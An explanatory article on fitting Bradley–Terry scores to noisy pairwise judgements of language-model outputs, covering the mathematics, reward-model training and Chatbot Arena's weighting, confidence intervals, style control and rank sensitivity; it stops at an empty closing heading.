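# Bradley–Terry ranking of model outputs from noisy pairwise judgements

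## How pairwise verdicts become scores

The Bradley–Terry model is a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each competitor a score, and the difference between two competitors' scores determines the probability that one beats the other. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists uses including chess, college sports, wine tasting, journal citations and the choice of fonts. Developers of large language models now use it too. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt, each from a different language model, and judges which is better. The rater may be a member of the public, a specialist or another language model (an "LLM judge"). Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to thousands of these verdicts, many of which contradict one another, gives each language model one score.

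Raters make mistakes, guess, rush and disagree with one another. The fitting method determines how much of this noise ends up in the scores instead of averaging out.

### Why raters compare instead of grading

When a rater compares two responses, the rater's general severity affects both, so it cancels out. Differences in severity are a problem for the more obvious procedure, in which raters grade each response from 1 to 7 and the grades are averaged. One rater may give a 5 where another would give a 6, and the same rater may be stricter in the evening than in the morning.

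A verdict between two responses carries only one bit of information, while a grade out of 100 can take a hundred values and can be converted into comparisons afterwards. Even so, direct comparisons can be more accurate than converted grades. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They ran seven tasks with 100 workers each, randomly assigning each worker either to type a number for every item or to compare items in pairs. The researchers then converted the typed numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. For distances between cities, the converted numbers put 46 per cent of pairs in the wrong order, against 17 per cent for direct comparison; for the areas of circles, the figures were 18 and 6 per cent. Direct comparison had the lower error rate in all seven tasks.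 However, the difference was small for advertising taglines (31 against 29 per cent, counting disagreement between workers as error), the task most like judging a piece of writing. Workers who compared were also faster, taking 144 seconds rather than 525 to look for spelling mistakes, for example, although this is presumably partly because they gave fewer answers when the items were paired.

Lower noise per answer does not guarantee more accurate scores, because each comparison carries so little information. Shah and colleagues therefore derived the smallest error that any estimation method can guarantee. For $d$ items, $n$ answers and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the squared error per item is $d\sigma^2/n$ with grades, and some constant times the same expression with comparisons. Both errors shrink at the same rate as $n$ grows, so comparison is more accurate once its noise is low enough.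 Their upper and lower bounds on the constant are far apart, so it is unclear how low the noise must be, and they advise trying both methods first on a few items with known answers. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a later study with eight participants, also found comparison faster than direct rating and more consistent between raters.

The case for comparing is fairly good for human raters, but the evidence for LLM judges is mixed. *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like responses sound in 47 languages, found that LLM judges picked the preferred response more accurately, by up to 18 per cent, when they saw two responses side by side than when they graded them separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs that a judge had already decided and rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more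 flattering. The preference flipped in about 35 per cent of cases under pairwise judging and in 9 per cent under separate grades. When two responses were equally good by construction, the judges called a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent of comparisons, while their separate grades agreed in 85 to 93 per cent. Separate grades may be steadier partly because they miss small differences. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between the two methods, partly because many judges gave every reply the same grade.

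### The formula

Give each model $i$ a positive number $\gamma_i$, its strength. The Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j}.$$

A model of strength 3 beats a model of strength 1 three times out of four. It is usually handier to work with the logarithm $s_i = \ln \gamma_i$, which is the model's score. The same formula then reads

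$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

The probability that $i$ beats $j$ depends only on the gap $s_i - s_j$, which equals the logarithm of the odds that $i$ wins. At a gap of 0, the two models are equally likely to win. The stronger model wins 73 per cent of the time at a gap of 1 and 95 per cent at a gap of 3.

Readers who know logistic regression have met this already. Make a table with one row per verdict and one column per model. In each row put +1 under the model whose response stood on the left, −1 under the one on the right, and 0 everywhere else; the outcome is 1 if the left response won. An ordinary logistic regression on that table, without an intercept, returns the scores as its coefficients. (With an intercept, it also estimates how much a response gains merely from standing on the left.)

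Adding 5 to every score does not change the gaps between scores or the win probabilities, so the absolute level has to be set by convention rather than by the verdicts. One convention makes the scores sum to zero; another sets a chosen reference model to zero. Newman (2022) points out in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* that under the first convention, a model's strength is its odds of beating an average competitor, one whose strength is 1. Public leaderboards instead follow the Elo system from chess. They multiply scores by 400/ln 10, about 174, and add an arbitrary constant such as 1,000, so a rating of 1,300 is meaningful only in comparison with other ratings. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64 per cent of the time.

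### Where the curve comes from

The idea that a hidden scale lies behind inconsistent verdicts is older than the Bradley–Terry formula. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone argued that an observer's impression of a handwriting specimen fluctuates from one viewing to the next, and that the observer prefers whichever specimen seems better at that moment. Thurstone spaced his scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal curve. In his simplest case, all specimens fluctuate equally and independently. The distance between two specimens, measured in standard deviations of the fluctuation, is then $\sqrt{2}$ times the normal deviate that corresponds to the observed share of wins.

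Ernst Zermelo published the logistic version in 1929 to rate chess players from unfinished tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it is named after them. This version fits Thurstone's account if the impressions fluctuate according to a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, because the difference between two such fluctuations follows a logistic distribution.

The normal and logistic curves differ mainly in the tails. If both are scaled to give a 70 per cent chance of winning at some gap in strength, then at four times that gap the normal curve gives 98.2 per cent and the logistic curve 96.7. The logistic curve therefore implies nearly twice as many upsets between very unequal models. In practice the two curves usually produce very similar fits, as Hamilton and his co-authors report. The logistic curve is more convenient because its odds multiply along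 a chain, so if A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A beats C at 6 to 1. Also, given how often each pair met, the models' win totals contain all the information the verdicts provide about their strengths.

### Fitting the scores

Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of times $i$ beat $j$, and $n_{ij} = w_{ij}+w_{ji}$ the number of times raters compared the two. If the verdicts are independent, the probability of the whole record, its likelihood, is the product

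$$L(\gamma) = \prod_{i,j} \left(\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j}\right)^{w_{ij}}.$$

The fit picks the strengths that make this as large as possible. Taking logarithms, differentiating with respect to $\gamma_i$ and setting the result to zero gives one equation per model:

$$\sum_j w_{ij} = \sum_j n_{ij}\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j}.$$

On the left stands the number of wins that model $i$ had, and on the right the number that the formula predicts for it. So at the best fit every model's predicted wins equal its actual wins. The equations have no closed solution in general, but dividing out $\gamma_i$ turns them into a recipe, which Zermelo already used:

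$$\gamma_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)}.$$

Start anywhere, compute new strengths from the old, and repeat until they stop moving.

Suppose three models are compared ten times per pair, and A beats B 7–3, B beats C 6–4, and A beats C 8–2. The win totals are 15, 9 and 6. All strengths start at 1, so each model's first denominator is 10/2 + 10/2 = 10, and the first round gives strengths of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6. In the second round, A's denominator is 10/(1.5 + 0.9) + 10/(1.5 + 0.6) = 8.93, so its strength becomes 15/8.93 = 1.68; B falls to 0.83 and C to 0.53. The ratio of A's strength to C's is 2.5 after the first round, then 3.20, 3.50 and 3.64. Each round roughly halves the remaining error, and the ratio settles at 3.79. Rescaled so that their product is 1, the final strengths are 2.10 for A, 0.86 for B and 0.55 for C. The scores are the logarithms of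 these strengths, 0.74 for A, −0.15 for B and −0.59 for C.

| Pair | Verdicts | Fitted probability | Gap | Gap on the 400-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 7–3 | 0.709 | 0.890 | 154.6 |
| B over C | 6–4 | 0.609 | 0.442 | 76.8 |
| A over C | 8–2 | 0.791 | 1.332 | 231.4 |

With the average set to 1,000, a leaderboard would show A at 1,129, B at 974 and C at 897. Thirty verdicts leave a wide margin of error around all three scores. The fitted probabilities miss the observed shares slightly because the formula has only two free score gaps to match three shares. The first two rows of verdicts imply odds of 7/3 × 6/4 = 3.5 for A over C, raters who compared A and C directly gave odds of 4, and the fitted odds fall between the two.

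Zermelo's recipe can be slow when there are many competitors. Newman rearranges the same equations into

$$\gamma_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\gamma_j/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)}{\sum_j w_{ji}/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)}$$

and proves that this reaches the same answer. With 1,000 simulated players and 50,000 games it took 12 rounds on average, against about 1,270 for Zermelo's version. In the example above, one round already makes A 3.52 times as strong as C. The new strengths have to go in one model at a time, however. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey of the field, cite a result that updating all of them at once may diverge when nearly all comparisons run between two camps.

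### When no finite fit exists

If A had won all twenty of its comparisons, any increase in its score would make that record more probable, so the likelihood would have no maximum and the score would go to infinity. The score of a model that loses every comparison goes to negative infinity. If every model from one laboratory always beats every model from another, the gap between the two groups' scores also grows without limit, even if the models within each group can be ranked normally.

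A different failure occurs when raters compare A only with B, and C only with D. The verdicts then determine the score gap within each pair but not between the pairs. The comparisons must link all the models, directly or through intermediaries. Finite scores also require that, however the models are split into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that this condition is necessary and sufficient. Real data sometimes fail it, and Newman dropped three of 66 vervet monkeys from a record of fights to satisfy it.

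Dropping competitors is awkward on a leaderboard, where a new model may win its first dozen comparisons. The usual remedy is to penalise extreme scores, which is equivalent to adding a prior, an assumption about which scores are plausible before any verdict comes in. Newman's prior amounts to giving every competitor two imaginary games against an average opponent, one won and one lost. If A has beaten B ten times out of ten and there are no other models, the fit without a prior makes the gap between their scores infinite. With the imaginary games, the gap is 2.76, or about 480 points, and A's estimated chance of beating B again is 94 per cent.

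Two imaginary games have a large effect on a model with ten real games and almost none on a model with ten thousand, so the prior mainly affects models with few verdicts. It also has the drawback of producing an answer when the comparisons split into groups with no verdicts linking them. If A is compared only with B, and C only with D, the fit still places A relative to C, but only because the prior centres both pairs on the same average, without any evidence from raters.

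### What the formula assumes

Multiplying the probabilities of the verdicts is correct only if the verdicts are independent given the scores. If a rater who prefers bulleted lists gives fifty verdicts, they count as fifty separate pieces of evidence, even though forty of them may reflect that one preference. Fang and colleagues add the condition that the choice of which models to compare must not depend on the models' strengths.

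The formula also puts all raters and all prompts on one scale. Thurstone had doubts about this when he moved from a single observer to a group, and he thought it safe only if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". If half the raters prefer A by a gap of 2 and the other half prefer B by the same gap, the pooled verdicts are even and A and B get equal scores, although hardly anyone considers them equal. Milder mixtures also distort the scores. If A leads by 2 on half the prompts and by 0 on the rest, A wins 69 per cent of the time overall, which corresponds to a gap of 0.80 rather than the average of 1. The basic formula also assumes that all raters are equally reliable and that every comparison has a winner, but extensions relax both assumptions.

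Bradley–Terry's strongest restriction is that it cannot represent cycles. If A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then under the model A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Statisticians call this property strong stochastic transitivity. Rock-paper-scissors violates it. Suppose A beats B 7–3, B beats C 7–3 and C beats A 7–3, perhaps because A's responses are more thorough than B's, B's are clearer than C's, and C's are friendlier than A's. Each model wins ten of its twenty comparisons, so the best-fitting scores are equal and every fitted probability is one half, even though the true rate for each of these three results may be 70 per cent.

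Bradley–Terry requires preferences to be free of cycles, and it also requires the odds of A beating C to equal the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C. Suppose A beats B 70 per cent of the time, B beats C 60 per cent and A beats C 70 per cent. These rates contain no cycle, but they don't fit Bradley–Terry, because the first two imply a rate of 78 per cent for A over C. With 53 models there are 1,378 pairwise probabilities, and the formula derives all of them from 52 score gaps.

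A table of scores does not show when this goes wrong. Suppose the three models above had a different record, in which A and B split their comparisons 5–5, C beat B 6–4, and A beat C 10–0. The win totals would still be 15, 9 and 6, so every score would be the same as before. B would still rank above C, although raters who compared those two directly preferred C. Readers can detect the problem only by comparing the fitted probability with the observed win share for each pair.

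### Ranking models and training reward models

The same formula has a second use in AI, and the two are easy to confuse. A leaderboard gives each model one number that summarises its performance over all prompts. A reward model is a neural network that gives a number to each single response, and developers use it to train a language model towards responses that raters prefer. In this second use the competitors are two responses to one prompt, often from the same model. If $r(x,y)$ is the network's output for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that raters prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

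$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents as the canonical procedure. This is again logistic regression on differences, with a network in place of a list of scores. The arbitrary constant also reappears, but now each prompt can have its own. Because raters only compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt leaves every probability unchanged, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows. The verdicts therefore give no basis for comparing rewards across prompts, such as the reward of a poem with that of a piece of code.

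The data also differ in how often each item is compared. The survey by Fang and colleagues lists Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, with 136,000 comparisons among 53 models, so each model is compared thousands of times on average. HH-RLHF, a well-known dataset for training reward models, has 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 responses, or one comparison per response. If each response had its own free score, no finite fit would exist, because the winner of each pair would never have lost. Training still works because the same network scores every response, so what it learns from one pair about, say, invented citations carries over to responses it was not trained on.

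Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model needs only to put responses in the right order, and they propose training one with ordinary binary classifiers instead. Their argument is convincing when developers use the reward model to pick the best of several responses, but less so when a training procedure averages rewards, because the gaps between scores then matter too. The gaps always matter on a leaderboard, because they give a lead of 100 points its meaning. Careless verdicts also affect the two uses differently, because a leaderboard collects thousands of verdicts about each model, whereas a pair of responses in reward-model data may have only one.

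## Chatbot Arena: ranking models from public votes

Chatbot Arena is a free website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous language models and vote on which response is better. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and partner universities launched it in April 2023. The company Arena, formerly LMArena, has since taken it over. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024. On 22 November 2026, the site's text leaderboard listed 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

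Google's Gemini 4 Carbon stood first that day with 1,527 points, Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520, and the model in fifteenth place had 1,493. Carbon's 7-point lead over Argon means that raters would prefer its response 51 per cent of the time, and its 34-point lead over the fifteenth model means 55 per cent. These gaps are small enough that details of the ranking procedure can change the order of the leading models.

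### From a prompt to a usable verdict

A visitor types any prompt, and the site shows responses from two models side by side with the names hidden. If undecided, the visitor can continue the conversation with both models before voting for a winner, a tie or "both are bad". The site then reveals which models wrote the responses. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the leaderboard excludes votes cast after the names are visible and votes from a separate mode in which visitors choose the two models themselves.

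Visitors write the prompts, so they determine what the leaderboard measures. In the early data, 77 per cent of conversations were in English. Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts into 600 topics, none larger than about 1 per cent of the total. They used an LLM judge to compare GPT-4 with the weaker Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97 per cent of the time on programming games in Python but only 53 per cent of the time on film recommendations. A leaderboard with more programmers among its visitors would show a wider gap between the two models.

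Arena discards some verdicts before the fit. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes the main filters, which Arena strengthened in July 2025. For the most frequent 0.5 per cent of prompts, Arena keeps only a limited number of conversations, so that a greeting typed by thousands of visitors does not count thousands of times. This removes about 10 per cent of all verdicts. Arena also uses a language model to filter out conversations in which the visitor tries to find out which model is answering, for example by asking "What is your name?". These account for less than 4 per cent of verdicts. Since September 2025, Arena has also removed verdicts from visitors whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal.

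### Why Arena replaced Elo updates with a batch fit

Arena's first leaderboard used the Elo system, which changes two ratings after every comparison. If $R_A$ is model A's rating and $p$ is the probability that the current ratings give A of winning, the new rating is

$$R_A^{\text{new}} = R_A + K(S-p),$$

where $S$ is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. The constant $K$ sets the size of the step; 32 is a common choice.

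The result depends on the order of the comparisons. Suppose models A and B both start at 1,000 and each beats the other once. If A wins first, it rises to 1,016 and then drops to 998.5, because a model loses more points when it is rated above its opponent. If A loses first, it ends at 1,001.5. A batch fit would give the two models equal scores in both cases.

Elo ratings also never settle, because the last comparison always moves them as much as the first did. If a model meets equally strong opponents whose ratings are fixed at the right value, then with $K = 32$ its rating fluctuates around the true value with a standard deviation of about 53 points, however many verdicts come in. Cutting $K$ to 4 reduces this to about 19 points, but the rating then needs hundreds of comparisons to recover from a wrong starting value. Both standard deviations are larger than the 7-point gap between first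 and second place.

Arena describes this failure to converge as both the benefit and the drawback of such online updates. The updates can follow a competitor whose strength changes, which is useful for ranking chess players, who improve and decline. A released language model mostly stays the same, so there is no reason to give its old verdicts less weight than its new ones. A batch fit of the Bradley–Terry model uses all verdicts at once and ignores their order. Chiang and colleagues say they switched to it because its scores are better for statistical estimation.

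The published comparison of the two methods is less one-sided. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) ran four methods on the same 244,978 Arena comparisons among 57 models. Besides Elo and Bradley–Terry, they tested Glicko, which extends Elo by tracking the uncertainty of each rating, and a Markov chain, in which an imaginary walker moves from model to model and tends to stop at winners. They first found sets of three models where most raters preferred A to B and B to C, then checked whether each method's ranking kept that order. Bradley–Terry kept it in 77 per cent of cases, Elo in 68, Glicko in 57 and the Markov chain in 51.

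They then fitted each method to three quarters of the comparisons and predicted the winners of the rest. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted wins that were correct with the share of actual wins that the method predicted. Elo scored 0.90, Glicko 0.88 and Bradley–Terry 0.82. On a second dataset, in which 11 models had met about equally often, all the methods scored 0.87 or 0.88. Daynauth and colleagues conclude that uneven sampling makes Bradley–Terry less accurate and leads it to overrate strong models. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses, and for which Elo scored 0.95 and Bradley–Terry 0.82. But a rule that predicted a win for GPT-4 Turbo every time would score 0.86 on that record, and a fixed set of ratings could hardly do better when nearly all the opponents are weaker. It is hard to see how Elo could reach 0.95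 by predicting individual verdicts, so this result shouldn't count for much until someone reproduces it. In the same study, Elo's performance also varied strongly with $K$ and was best when $K$ was below the usual 32.

### Correcting for unequal sampling

Some pairs of models are compared far more often than others. The January 2024 data contain 3,053 comparisons of GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 2.1 and only 106 with Llama 2 7B. This was partly deliberate, since a vote between two similar models is more informative than one between a strong and a weak model. Chiang and colleagues also designed a sampling rule that favours the pairs for which one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most. In a simulation based on real scores, estimating the win rates to a given precision took 4,400 votes with this rule and 6,800 with random sampling. The saving was small for estimating the scores, which took 16,400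 votes with the rule and 17,200 with random sampling.

Under the current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, each public model typically has an equal chance of being drawn, with adjustments. An earlier version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, gave the example of sampling new and leading models more often.

If the Bradley–Terry formula held exactly, unequal sampling would make some scores less precise without shifting any of them. When the formula is only approximately right, the fit is closest for the pairs that meet most often, so the sampling can change the ranking. In the earlier cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 per cent of the time, the scores are equal only because all pairs meet equally often. If A and B meet ten times as often as either meets C, the fit puts A 124 points above B, with C halfway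 between, although raters' preferences have not changed.

To prevent this, Arena gives each verdict a weight. Let $P(A_t)$ be the probability with which the site chose the pair $A_t$ shown in comparison $t$, and $\ell_t$ the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the verdict. The fit then minimises

$$\sum_t \frac{1}{P(A_t)}\,\ell_t.$$

If the site picks one pair of models a tenth as often as another, each vote on the rarer pair counts ten times as much. All pairs then have the same total weight, and the scores in the example are equal again.

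The weights make the scores noisier. If a model has 9,000 verdicts against one opponent and 1,000 against another, and both opponents must count equally, its 10,000 verdicts are only as informative as 3,600 equally weighted ones. Arena reported wider intervals and more ties when it introduced an improved weighting scheme in July 2025. The effect on the scores may be small, since Daynauth and colleagues saw a negligible change when they tried a weighted regression on the older data.

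Arena says that because of the reweighting, its scores "remain unbiased" however it sets the sampling probabilities. This is true only in the sense that the weighted fit estimates the scores that would result if every pair of models met equally often, and it requires every pair to have some chance of meeting. Many of the 90,951 pairs among the 427 models can never meet because Arena retired one model before the other existed. Reweighting cannot supply these missing comparisons, so the scores of new and old models are linked only through chains of intermediate models. It also does not change the mix of visitors and prompts.

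### Intervals and ranks

Arena has computed the margin of error for a score in two ways, the first of which is the bootstrap. From a record of $n$ verdicts, the program draws $n$ at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and refits the scores. After many repetitions, the spread of each model's refitted scores shows how much its score would vary if a different sample of visitors had voted. In the version that Chiang and colleagues tested, the margin below the original score is the distance from that score to the 97.5th percentile of the refitted scores, and the margin above it is the distance to the 2.5th percentile, so a long tail above the score produces a wide margin below it.

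The alternative is a formula. Let $x_t$ be the row for comparison $t$ in the regression table, $w_t$ its weight, $y_t$ the outcome and $p_t$ the fitted probability. With one model's score fixed at zero, the covariance matrix of the other scores is approximately

$$V = H^{-1} G H^{-1}, \qquad H = \sum_t w_t\,p_t(1-p_t)\,x_t x_t^{\top}, \qquad G = \sum_t w_t^2\,(y_t-p_t)^2\,x_t x_t^{\top}.$$

Statisticians call this the sandwich estimate because $G$ sits between two copies of $H^{-1}$. $H$ measures how quickly the fit worsens as the scores move away from their best values, and $G$ measures how far the verdicts scatter around the predictions. If the formula is right and all weights are 1, $G$ and $H$ are about equal and $V$ reduces to $H^{-1}$, the textbook result. If the formula is wrong, the sandwich estimate is still valid in large samples, but the interval is then for the best-fitting score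 instead of a true one. The estimate still treats the verdicts as independent, so the interval is too narrow when they are not.

In simulations with up to 20 models, the sandwich intervals contained the true scores about as often as they should. Chiang and colleagues preferred them to bootstrap intervals because they were narrower in large samples. The public leaderboard nevertheless used the bootstrap until July 2025, when Arena switched to a closed-form formula of this kind and reported that it gave nearly identical intervals with far less computation.

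For a model with $n$ equally weighted verdicts against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is roughly $347/\sqrt{n}$ points. Arena lists a model once its score has stabilised, after at least 1,000 verdicts. With 1,000 verdicts, the 95 per cent interval is about ±22 points, wide enough to cover most of the current top fifteen. With 10,000, it is about ±7 points. To separate two models 7 points apart, Arena needs about 19,000 verdicts on each.

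Arena now publishes two kinds of rank. The raw rank is the model's place when all models are sorted by score. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst place that the intervals allow. The best place is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own, and the worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a post announcing the company's ranking code, prints ratings and intervals for ten models from data released in July 2025. Applying the rule to those ten gives these rank spreads for the top five:

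| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,124.1 | 1,117.6 to 1,130.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1,097.9 | 1,082.0 to 1,113.8 | 2 | 2 to 6 |
| Grok 4 | 1,093.3 | 1,078.4 to 1,108.3 | 3 | 2 to 8 |
| o3 | 1,079.4 | 1,072.9 to 1,085.9 | 4 | 2 to 9 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 1,078.1 | 1,071.3 to 1,084.9 | 5 | 2 to 9 |

Only first place is secure. For the other places, the rank spread is cautious, because two models' intervals can overlap even when the difference between their scores is statistically clear. For example, o3's interval overlaps with that of an experimental Llama 4 model in ninth place, rated 1,067.2. But o3 leads by 12.2 points, with a standard error of about 5.2 if the errors in the two scores are roughly independent, and chance would rarely produce a lead that large between equal models. The difference between two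 models' scores, with its own standard error, is therefore a better way to compare them than the rank spread.

The same intervals are too narrow for judging the list as a whole. Each is built to contain the true score 95 per cent of the time, so among 427 models, about 21 intervals can be expected to miss it. Chiang and colleagues therefore also computed wider intervals that hold for all the models at once. Based on 213,576 verdicts, the wider intervals put GPT-4 Turbo alone in first place and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 alone in second. The June version could have been anywhere from third to seventh, and the model at the bottom of the list anywhere from 19th to 37th.

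### Style as an extra term in the regression

Raters may prefer a response because it is long or neatly formatted. Since the fit is a logistic regression, Arena can add columns to the table that describe such features. The formula becomes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j+w\cdot x)}},$$

where $x$ lists the differences in style between the two responses and $w$ holds one coefficient for each feature. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, use this formula with four features taken from Arena's work on style, namely length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists.

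A coefficient is the change in the log-odds of winning when the feature's difference rises by one unit and both models stay the same. If lengths are measured in standard deviations and the coefficient for length is 0.25, being one standard deviation longer than its rival multiplies a response's odds of winning by 1.28, the same effect as a lead of 43 points. The scores $s_i$ now estimate how the models would compare if their responses had the same length and formatting.

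The regression can separate style from the model only because a model's responses vary. If one model's responses were always exactly one unit longer than its rivals', and other pairs never differed in length, no one could tell from the verdicts whether it won through length or quality. It is also unclear what should count as style. A longer response may contain a useful example or a necessary warning, and correcting for length removes some of the credit for that content. A model can also gain from flattery, jokes or emoji, which the four features don't measure. Style-controlled scores are best read next to the ordinary ones, and a model whose rank differs greatly between the two probably owes much of its rank to formatting.

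The coefficients can also differ between tasks. In August 2025 Arena found that style affected verdicts differently in web search than in ordinary chat, and it went back to the plain fit for its search leaderboard while it studied the difference.

Arena has used the same method to correct for other distortions. Since March 2026 it has interrupted 10 per cent of ordinary one-model conversations with a comparison of two randomly drawn models, and in May it began to count these votes. Voters favoured the response on the left and models made by the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added one term to the regression for each effect. The prompts were also longer and harder, and more of them involved coding, but the two new terms do not correct for this change.

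### The Arena-Rank code

LMArena released the code for the fit as Arena-Rank, an open-source Python package under the Apache 2.0 licence. It takes a table with columns for the two models' names and the winner, and returns scores with intervals. It can fit both the plain Bradley–Terry model and the version with extra terms. It is more than 30 times as fast as the earlier code because it uses closed-form intervals and JAX, a library for fast numerical computing. Users can prepare a dataset once and fit several ranking models to it, for example to see how much style control changes the ranking.

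Outsiders can audit only part of the leaderboard, although Arena says that the code and published data together allow anyone to audit it. Arena releases only a fraction of its data, and LMArena deliberately separated the ranking code from the steps that select and filter verdicts. Outsiders can therefore check that a given table of verdicts produces a given ranking, but they cannot rebuild the current leaderboard from the raw conversations.

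### Do the rankings agree with experts and known answers?

Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students at Berkeley to rejudge Arena comparisons, 160 for each of two pairs of models. The students did not know which models they were reading, checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. They agreed with the original visitor 73 to 83 per cent of the time, while two students agreed with each other 79 per cent of the time for one pair of models and 90 per cent for the other. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of this gap to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

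They regard this as good agreement, which is true of the order of the models but not of the size of the gaps between them. Visitors preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 13B in 81 per cent of comparisons, while the two students did so in 89 and 87 per cent. These rates correspond to gaps of about 254 points for the visitors and 370 and 329 for the students. Careless errors pull a win rate towards one half, so the visitors' scores lie closer together than those of careful raters, even when both put the models in the same order.

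Open-ended prompts have no answer key, so Remeli and Hardt used five benchmarks that do: MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond (difficult questions from many subjects), SimpleQA (factual questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks). They removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions and collected free-form responses from 10 to 27 models per benchmark. An LLM judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared pairs of responses without seeing the answer key and picked the one it was more confident was correct. Remeli and Hardt fitted Bradley–Terry scores to these verdicts and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by accuracy.

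The two rankings ordered 6 to 9 per cent of model pairs differently on four of the benchmarks, and 20 per cent on SimpleQA. The judge was the weakest model on SimpleQA, with 4.9 per cent correct, but surprisingly its pairwise verdicts still produced a useful ranking. When the same judge instead marked each response as right or wrong, the share of pairs ordered differently rose to 38 per cent. With o3, the best model on SimpleQA, as the judge, the two methods did about equally well.

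In about 58 per cent of the comparisons, both responses were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to rely on something other than correctness. Much of this was "echo", the repetition that some models produce after the final answer. Remeli and Hardt added such repetition to one of the two responses in 500 pairs from BIG-Bench Hard, with o3 as the judge. When both responses were right or both were wrong, the judge preferred the response on one side 65 per cent of the time without the added repetition, 29 per cent when it was added to that response, and 81 per cent when it was added to the other. When only one response was right, the added repetition had no clear effect. Weaker models repeat themselves more, so the judge's bias against repetition happened to improve the ranking. Correcting for style and for the judge's preference for models from its own family changed the rankings little.

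This is good evidence that Bradley–Terry can produce a sound ranking from a poor judge's comparisons, but it only partly applies to Arena. The raters were language models asked about correctness, whereas Arena's visitors choose the response they like better. Remeli and Hardt also excluded models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another model's, and the leading models on Arena are very close together. They did not test what happens when a developer trains a model to win comparisons, which is a concern for a public leaderboard.

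### How few verdicts can change a rank

The 2025 paper *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* reaches the conclusion in its title, which follows from the arithmetic of the fit. Suppose two neighbours on the leaderboard each have 10,000 verdicts against evenly matched opponents. Deleting one of the higher model's wins over the lower shrinks the gap between them by about 0.07 points, so about 15 such deletions close a gap of one point. In November 2026 the models in third and fourth place were both listed at 1,512 points, and the next two ties in the top fifteen were at 1,502 and 1,498. If these models have about 10,000 verdicts each, deleting fewer than 15 well-chosen comparisons out of more than nine million could reverse the order within each tie. Reversing first and second place would take about 100 deletions.

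A verdict with a large weight has more influence than this, so reweighting makes rarely sampled pairs especially sensitive.

This is consistent with the confidence intervals, which describe random variation. Losing 15 verdicts at random would change almost nothing, because about as many would favour one model as the other. The calculation is relevant when someone can choose the verdicts, as a hostile visitor can, or when a filter happens to remove those that favour one model. When Arena rebuilt its data pipeline in January 2026 and applied its filters more consistently, it reported minimal changes in the rankings, with larger shifts possible where there were fewer verdicts. The rank spread also partly addresses the problem, since it shows neighbouring models like these as tied.

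### Private testing and selective submission

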